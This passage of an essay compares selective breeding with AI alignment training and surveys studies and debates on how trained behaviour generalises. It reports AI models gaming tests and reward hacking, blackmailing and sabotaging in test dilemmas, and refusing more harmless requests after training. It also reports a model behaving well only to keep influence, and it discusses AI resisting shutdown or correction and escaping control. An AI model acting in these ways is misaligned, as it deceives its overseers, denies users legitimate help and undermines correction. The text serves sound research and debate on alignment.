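The same problem affects other ways of containing the harm. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. On the usual questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When it was told to format its answers as Python text, the rate was 25%. The answers were still about wishes, boredom and making money, so the harm was as broad as before, but it appeared only when something in the prompt resembled the training data.

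This is a reason for caution about the good examples in Kaczér's experiment, which are also a kind of mixture. Kaczér's team chose its examples much more carefully, so they may work better, but the general questions in the table aren't enough to tell whether they do.

Further training on good examples reduced misaligned answers more. GPT-4o models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the Python instruction. That rate is low, though about ten times the rate without the instruction.

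Bolstad's flies had a similar weakness, because their changed wings depended on how well they were fed as larvae. A breeder can at least list the likely conditions to test, such as cold, hunger and crowding, but a developer who doesn't know which training examples were bad has little idea which prompts to try. The educational control in the original study of emergent misalignment also looks less harmless now. GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when questions had a similar educational framing, though GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

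Similarly, when MacDiarmid's reward-hacking models were given ordinary safety training, their misalignment disappeared in tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent, using tools to carry out a task.

### Good behaviour that spreads

Links between behaviours can also help a developer, just as links between survival and breeding help natural selection in the Rum deer. If training on bad health advice makes a model worse at everything else, training on good health advice might make it better.

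In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train two models with the same amount of computing. For one model, they replaced 5% of the usual training data with conversations about health and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution about risk and openness to correction. This model did better than the other on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by 11.3 percentage points on average. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, and so was one decline. On a test with impossible programming tasks, the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. On the questions from the original study of emergent misalignment, the improvement was small and could have been due to chance (0.840 to 0.877).

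A second model, trained on conversations from many fields, including health, also improved widely. A version trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness improved significantly on none of ten representative tests, compared with seven under the original reward. This suggests that the improvement depended partly on the reward, not only on the subject of the conversations.

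Whether this counts as a correlated response depends on how one defines the traits. Training directly rewarded truthfulness in health conversations, and the model also became more truthful in programming. This is more like Wilkinson's stalk-eyed flies, in which selection on males also changed females, than like dogs, in which changes to the face affected breathing. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that very different tests may depend on the same underlying tendency towards honesty, and treat this as part of their hypothesis.

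They also looked for such a tendency in existing models by checking whether models that did well on one alignment test did well on others. The average correlation between tests was only 0.107. A single common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15–21% expected by chance. So there seems to be a common factor, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. These correlations come from comparing finished models that differ in size, age and training, so they are closer to phenotypic correlations than genetic ones.

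The researchers checked several side traits in the model trained on many fields. It scored no lower than the comparison model in science, mathematics, programming and following instructions, but it refused more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations, so a user with a harmless question was nearly twice as likely to get a refusal. Refusals can't account for all of the improvement, because on questions that both models answered, the new model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests. The researchers reported these checks only for the broader training, so we don't know whether health training alone also increases refusals.

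### Teaching reasons or rehearsing the test

Good behaviour doesn't always spread this well. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, the model has a goal and a chance to achieve it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data:

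| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the second and third rows learned from the same kind of dilemmas and the same good choices, so most of the difference between 15% and 3% probably comes from the explanations. To get these explanations, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about ethics while it wrote the training answers, then removed the instructions before training. These instructions may also have changed the answers in other ways.

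The advice data in the last row never put the AI itself in a tempting situation, yet it worked as well as a set of test-like dilemmas 28 times its size. It also led to less misbehaviour in a separate automated audit covering a wider range of situations. Training on the test-like dilemmas improved the test scores but did not reduce misalignment in the separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky, because it makes the problem harder to detect without removing much of it. In breeding terms, they had selected so directly on one measurement that it no longer reflected the trait.

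Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail there. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such dilemmas.

Before training, Claude rewrote each answer in the advice data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

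Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a much less encouraging result from a similar method, training a model on documents about AI behaviour before post-training. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In realistic conversations and agent tasks, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, so it's hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

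Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* is compatible with this, since it reports the best datasets found after trying many versions, and most of the first attempts had also generalised poorly. The spread of bad behaviour in training is therefore not enough reason for a developer to assume that good behaviour will spread too.

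The tests in *Teaching Claude Why* covered three kinds of misconduct, and the audits covered a longer but limited list. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

### Optimising several tests at once

Cattle breeders stopped the decline in fertility by adding fertility to a selection index. The closest counterpart in AI training is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that Anthropic released in August 2026. In the study, AI agents (copies of Claude Opus 4.8) proposed methods for training small models, tried them and learned from the scores. The agents worked on ten problems, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, mostly one at a time.

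Each problem had three to five tests. For each test, the researchers measured the fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that the new model closed. They then combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. Unlike Hazel's index, this score doesn't let a large gain on one test make up for no progress on another. Suppose one method closes 90% of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third, while another closes 50% on all three. An index with equal weights would favour the first method, because its ordinary average is 60% and the second's is 50%. The geometric mean favours the second method, which scores 50% while the first scores 0%.

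The best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten problems, the top-ranked method also beat the original model on another test the agents had never seen. Results from optimising a single test did not carry over. The reported percentages are probably somewhat high, since each is the best of up to about 200 noisy attempts.

Several tests of deception measure one trait in different conditions, rather than several traits, much as egg companies house groups of half-sisters on different farms to see whether a trait holds up. While an agent worked on deception, its score didn't include the other nine problems, so results on deception could have improved while results on privacy got worse.

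To protect general ability, the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They counted a drop as significant only if the new model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original's. On a 500-question test where the original model scored 60%, the new model could score more than 8 percentage points lower before the method was rejected. The web version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), says more cautiously that the methods "largely" preserved capability.

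Other runs came closer to a selection index. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the score covered all ten problems. The researchers rejected any method that significantly worsened any of the ten, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice that it was being tested. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best method closed 65% of the gap, using about 2,400 examples. The released Claude Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

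That comparison is somewhat biased towards the automated method, because the 65% comes from the same kind of audit that the agent was optimising. Still, the result is closer to steering than anything else in this section, since the researchers improved ten traits together and set limits on two more. Chen and colleagues point out that the methods may have damaged unmeasured abilities, and that new or rare failures have no tests for an agent to optimise. They also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training in which MacDiarmid's models developed their bad behaviours.

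## Does success in breeding show that AI can be aligned?

In Chen's study, AI agents improved models that researchers could test, correct and throw away. Alignment researchers also worry about future systems that are better than people at nearly everything and might resist correction. Nobody can safely experiment on such systems, so much of the debate relies on analogies, including one with animal breeding.

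### Breeding and natural selection as analogies

Breeding was at first cited as a warning about selection. In *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the experiment with caged hens. By 58 weeks of age, 20% of the group-selected hens had died, compared with 54% of a control group and 89% of a commercial line with untrimmed beaks. Yudkowsky concluded that the strength and direction of selection depend on exactly how people set it up. A reader objected that hens in cramped cages are a special case, because breeders of cows, wheat and apples mostly ignore how individuals affect one another, and yields still go up every year.

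Yudkowsky's better-known argument is about natural selection, which over many generations favoured genes that left more copies. Yet people don't try to leave as many copies of their genes as they can, and many use contraception. Training an AI on one goal might likewise produce an AI that pursues a different goal, one that led to the same behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares devoted a chapter to this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

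Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputed the comparison in 2018, in a comment under Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He argued that developers, unlike natural selection, can check how a mind will behave in conditions it has never met. For example, they can train a model on cases where the intended goal and a likely substitute call for different actions, or where nobody seems to be watching. Christiano also thought that developers could choose an easier goal, which is to train an AI to accept correction. He considered this more like breeding an animal for docility than like breeding it to care about some complicated purpose, and he thought people had a reasonable chance of being able to breed docile superhumans with existing methods.

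In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano called animal breeding a better analogy for AI training than natural selection, because people shape AI training deliberately. He thought that humans bred to be friendly and accept correction would quite likely turn out that way, at least within the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully, he thought it might break down only "at a level very far beyond current human abilities".

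*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* makes a different criticism of the natural-selection analogy, using the example of a moth breeder who likes pale wings. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a variant for pale wings, 48 carry one and 16 carry none. The breeder keeps all 36 of the palest moths, 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 dark ones, which raises the variant's frequency from 0.60 to 0.675. If every chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, each copy of the pale variant leaves 45 copies on average and each copy of the dark variant leaves 32.5. These figures are the variants' fitness. They measure how strongly the breeder selected for pale wings, but the breeder was not selecting for fitness. On this view, natural selection never selected for fitness either, but for particular traits, such as caring for one's children, which people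 still have.

This is a good reason not to expect people to pursue fitness for its own sake. It's less reassuring about AI, because breeders may not be selecting for the trait they have in mind. The moth breeder keeps moths that *look* pale, which include half of the dark ones. A developer who rewards answers that look honest likewise rewards dishonest answers that pass as honest.

### The argument in five premises

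Put together, the case for optimism runs roughly as follows:

1. Breeders reliably move the traits they choose.
2. This shows that they have steering ability.
3. Training an AI resembles breeding or improves on it.
4. The trait that a safe AI needs is more like docility than like a complex goal.
5. A trait instilled in this way will hold in situations that nobody has tested.

This argument is a reconstruction, and it is stronger than anything Christiano wrote. He said that breeding suggests a "much more tentative conclusion" than natural selection does, and he did not claim that it proves alignment will work.

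The first premise is the safest. The best objection to it is that the record comes from a biased sample of species. People have domesticated only a tiny minority of the world's animals, and each took a long time. Fur traders failed for years to get foxes to breed in captivity. So breeders' success in making animals docile partly reflects which animals would breed in captivity. But once a species does, most of its traits respond to selection, and developers have already passed the equivalent stage with language models, since fine-tuning easily changes their behaviour.

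The second premise doesn't follow from the first, because a target trait can respond equally well whether or not the breeder could have kept the side traits from changing. The best reply is that breeders have sometimes controlled side traits too. They lengthened the shin bones of mice without changing their weight, and improved both milk yield and fertility in dairy cows. These cases support a weaker premise, that breeders can often control traits they measure and select on together.

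Christiano's example was docile *superhumans*, so a breeder would have to control two traits, raising intelligence enormously while keeping docility high. Nobody knows the genetic correlation between the two. No breeder has ever produced an animal more intelligent than its keepers, so the history of domestication contains no example of this combination.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, comes close to addressing this. It suggests improving a model's alignment and capability together and stopping often to check the alignment. This is like selecting on an index, and it seems much better than raising capability first. The size of the trade-off depends on how strongly alignment and capability are linked, and on whether that link changes as capability rises. The change in the mice's shin bones was small compared with the change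 in capability that AI developers have in mind.

### Is training better than breeding?

The 2026 post mainly defends the third premise. It argues that training resembles breeding because people choose the conditions and what to reward in both cases, but that training has two advantages. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter directly, while breeders have to wait for useful variants to appear. A language model can also describe in detail what people want in a companion, while a dog's genes contain no description of it.

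That last advantage is probably the most important. Natural selection could not have given early humans the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. In an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Joe Carlsmith points out that language models, by contrast, learn what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean early in training, from human text. A developer can then try to tie the model's behaviour to a concept it already has.

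But a model that has learned what honesty is can still lie. The 2026 post gives the example of a base model that has memorised a developer's whole statement of good conduct and can still imitate a badly behaved character. It argues that post-training can connect such concepts to behaviour, and describes models that recognise a distressed user's irrational belief and gently question it. However, being able to choose what to reward is an advantage only if the developer chooses well. In the usual failure the post describes, the model agrees with the user's delusion because developers have also trained it to please users.

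The post calls dogs "somewhat reassuring". Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces. The breeds that attack people unprompted were mostly bred for aggression. Comparing dogs with wolves has the same weakness as comparing tame foxes with wild ones, since it attributes everything that changed in about ten thousand years of living with people to selection for friendliness. The post also says that friendliness may not be enough, because superintelligent dogs might replace us with companions who were better at being owners.

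### Free traits and linked traits

Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving a personal view, used tigers to answer the breeding analogy in 2025. Tigers' prey have trouble telling orange from green, so selection for hiding from prey did not stop tigers from becoming bright orange, a colour that people find conspicuous. Sabien expects AI training, likewise, to change the behaviours that developers test while others move "sideways" without anyone noticing. Sabien also cites bulldogs and pugs, which breeders could not produce without causing breathing trouble.

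These examples illustrate different problems. The tiger's colour was a free trait. Orange and green hid the tiger equally well from its prey, so selection for camouflage didn't favour either. The bulldog's breathing seems to be a linked trait, which got worse because the skull became shorter.

In breeding, free traits change mainly by drift. If many lines start from the same stock, the variance among their averages after t generations is roughly

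V_A × t / N

where V_A is the trait's additive genetic variance and N is the effective number of parents. Take the side trait from the earlier two-trait example, with a variance of 9, and suppose it has no link to the target. With 45 parents, the variance among lines after five generations is 9 × 5/45 = 1, so a typical line has moved by about 1 unit, up or down. With the genetic correlation of 0.5 used earlier, the side trait instead rises by 1.5 per generation, or 7.5 in total, in every line apart from some scatter. After 20 generations the typical drift is 2 units and the linked change is 30, if the covariance stays the same.

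| | Free trait | Linked trait |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the programme from the same start | Changes in different directions | Changes in the same direction |
| Pushing the target harder | No consistent effect | Larger change |
| Pushing the target the other way | No consistent effect | Change reverses |
| Keeping the best of several lines | Helps a lot | Helps a little |
| Holding the trait still | Costs almost nothing | Costs part of the gain in the target |

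Keeping the best of ten lines gains about 1.5 standard deviations on average. In the example, that would more than cancel the typical drift over five generations, but would only reduce a linked change of 7.5 to about 6. To reduce it further, the breeder would have to select against the link or find a different target, as chicken breeders did when they selected for feed conversion instead of weight.

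A developer can do the equivalent of raising replicate lines by training several copies of a model on the same examples in different orders. If a side behaviour improves in some copies and gets worse in others, it is probably independent of the trait being trained and easy to keep stable once someone measures it. If it gets worse in every copy, and by more than in matched controls, the developer should look for a link. Emergent misalignment looks linked by this test, since it appears in many models and far less in matched controls.

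Another participant in the discussion with Sabien pointed out that orange fur doesn't spoil a tiger's camouflage, so the example could equally suggest that developers will get what they select for, plus some oddities. These free traits become a problem if conditions change, as they would for a tiger whose prey could see orange, or if people cared about the traits all along but forgot to measure them.

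How far a trait can drift when no one selects for it also depends on where it starts. Sabien argues that dog breeders begin with a creature whose basic nature they know, so even the traits they ignore remain doglike, while an AI has no such known core. Pretraining on human text partly provides one. In Kaczér's experiment, models behaved much better outside the subject they were trained on when a penalty kept their answers close to the original model's. Staying close to the original helps only if the original was acceptable. Carlsmith is more optimistic than MIRI, but still thinks it plausible that current models' motives would look quite alien if we understood them.

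### Counting the possible outcomes

Sabien also argues more broadly that training probably won't produce the system the developer had in mind. Training rewards a model for passing tests, and a vast number of different systems could pass the same tests, most of them not what the developer wants.

A critic in the same discussion replied that counting is not enough, because neural networks favour simple functions. In an invented example, a model can answer each of 20 questions honestly or dishonestly, and training checks only 10 of them. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of answers that are honest on every checked question. If all of them are equally likely, the chance that the model is also honest on the other 10 is 1 in 1,024. A preference for simple functions could change that chance greatly.

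Now suppose that each extra bit in a pattern's shortest description halves its probability. "Always be honest" takes 5 bits, "be honest only when someone will check" takes 7, and each of the other 1,022 patterns takes 20. The model then has about a 78% chance of always being honest, about a 20% chance of being honest only when someone will check, and about a 2% chance of following any of the other patterns. The one simple alternative to constant honesty is therefore much more likely than all the complex patterns combined. If the two simple rules swapped description lengths, their probabilities would swap too.

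There is evidence that training is fairly regular in practice. The critic cited Draxler and colleagues, who found in 2018 that a continuous path along which the loss stays low can connect the results of separate training runs. Moschella and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained on different data can learn such similar internal representations that one model can use another's without further training. These findings count against a suggestion in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that a powerful AI's preferences might come out differently every time. They don't show that the preferences will come out as intended, and the critic didn't claim that they do.

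Sabien accepted that there is a bias towards simple functions but didn't think it was strong enough to remove the problem. If the critic is right, though, free traits are less worrying and linked traits are more worrying. A model that learns the simplest rule that fits the bad medical advice it was trained on may well learn to give bad advice in general. That failure would at least be regular and repeatable, and so easier to study.

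Part of the disagreement is over the burden of proof. Sabien thinks developers should have to show that a powerful AI is safe, rather than critics having to show that it is dangerous. No developer could show that every trait of a model was acceptable, just as no breeder could for a new breed. Developers could show that the traits they measured but were not selecting for did not change across repeated training runs, including some traits they had not used in designing the training. That would be useful evidence, but well short of what Sabien asks for.

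### Is accepting correction one trait?

The fourth premise makes the breeding analogy attractive. If a safe AI had to share human values exactly, success in breeding docile animals would be little evidence that AI can be aligned. Christiano suggests aiming instead for corrigibility, which means that the AI accepts correction, including being switched off or having its goals changed.

Carlsmith supports aiming for something like this because it leaves room for error. An AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal with enormous power could cause a terrible result, but one whose grasp of "follow instructions safely" is slightly wrong may still refuse every opportunity to take over. Similarly, image classifiers make mistakes no person would, yet many are reliable enough to use.

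But people use "corrigibility" to mean several things. Carlsmith notes that it can mean submitting to shutdown and to changes in one's values, or just being safe despite having imperfect values. An agent can be safe without being submissive, as most people would resist being killed or brainwashed but have no plans to exterminate anyone. An AI might also let people switch it off whenever they liked, but deceive them so that they never wanted to. Or it might switch itself off immediately, which would make it safe but useless.

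An AI that accepts correction from anybody will accept it from a thief, so the AI also needs to recognise who is entitled to correct it. Docility leaves similar gaps in animals, since a dog that obeys its owner may still chase sheep.

The breeding analogy is strongest if all of these properties depend on one underlying trait. Developers could then train on whichever property was easiest to measure and expect the others to follow. Suppose six properties each hold in 95% of situations. All six hold in 95% of situations if they always fail together, but in only about 74% (0.95⁶) if they fail independently, in which case developers would need to test and train each one. Some properties may also conflict, so that training for one makes another worse.

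Carlsmith describes a conflict of this kind. Companies will want AIs that pursue long-term results persistently when told to, and more power helps with almost any long-term result. The AI therefore has to be good at finding ways to succeed but turn down some of the most effective ones. Forbidding particular methods may not be enough. An AI that won't lie may find other ways to gain power, and a more capable AI will find more of them.

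Yudkowsky goes further and argues that deference is unnatural for a mind. He compares building a deferential AI to building an excellent mathematician who sincerely believes 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17) and never corrects the mistake. Such a mind might be possible, but nearly everything else it learned would conflict with the false belief. Similarly, an AI that reasons well about how to reach its goals would keep finding reasons not to let people interfere.

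The best reply to the claim that deference makes no sense for a capable mind is that restraint doesn't have to be a goal that competes with other goals. Carlsmith compares it to a person who refuses to lie now even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later. This person only checks whether the present action is a lie, and isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. An AI could likewise check whether an action would resist correction. This seems to me a fair answer, but it doesn't show that training would produce such restraint, and Carlsmith agrees that the tension with long-term goals is real.

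The little evidence available suggests that alignment consists of several partly linked traits. In Jagadeesh's comparison of existing models, results on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only about 0.1. In the models that Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned, answers to the usual misalignment questions predicted deception poorly. Neither result is specifically about accepting correction. Researchers could test that more directly by adapting the butterfly experiment. They would train some small, contained models to accept shutdown but resist changes to their goals, and train other copies to do the reverse. If the models easily learned either behavior without the other, developers would need to train and test both. If they didn't, that would be some of the best evidence yet for the fourth premise.

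### Situations nobody has tested

Even a perfectly docile breed has only ever lived under human control. One critic of the breeding analogy argues that it leaves out the most important change, from a system with few options to one with a great many, including taking over. People can't properly test how a system would behave after that change. They could expand its options gradually, but a disloyal general given one battalion at a time might behave until the army was big enough to rebel with, and an AI system might do the same. They could also stage a fake opportunity to seize power, but a clever system might not believe it.

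Christiano replies that developers never need to make one great leap. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that they can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises. In 2018 he also suggested that a system nearly as intelligent as the new one could help supervise it, which would keep the gap between the new system and its trainer small.

Some people expect a sudden leap in AI because human abilities seem to have taken off suddenly. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that this happened for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. For most of our history, nearly everything a person learned was lost when they died. Once people could pass on substantial knowledge, progress became much faster. AI training has no such bottleneck, because developers put most of their computing into one large model rather than into millions of separate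 ones whose learning they throw away. If Pope is right, this removes one reason to expect a jump, but it doesn't tell us whether a docile system would stay docile if its abilities rose gradually to the same level.

Small steps help mainly if people notice when something goes wrong. Suppose capability rises in 50 steps, and at each step there is a 1% chance that the system stops accepting correction. The chance of getting through all 50 is about 61%. If developers catch and repair nine out of ten failures in time, the chance rises to about 95%. But they may have little time to notice failures, as Christiano himself expects only a short gap between weak AI systems and very strong ones.

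He also accepts that, above some level of ability, an AI with almost any motive would behave well in training, because behaving well is how it keeps its influence. Selecting for good behaviour would then do little to separate trustworthy systems from the others. This weakens the breeding analogy considerably, because breeders don't have this problem. Belyaev's foxes could not have known that their tameness scores decided which of them would breed, so none of them was friendly in order to be bred.

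The breeding record may still be relevant to AI systems that can't yet plan in this way, or that have few opportunities to do harm. Carlsmith argues that an AI only has to behave safely in the situations it actually meets, and that developers can limit which dangerous options it has. He hopes such systems could help make later ones safe. But he calls it "extremely dangerous" to trust that smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives will turn down chances for power. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that this might work, but he shares their alarm that anyone would have to try it.
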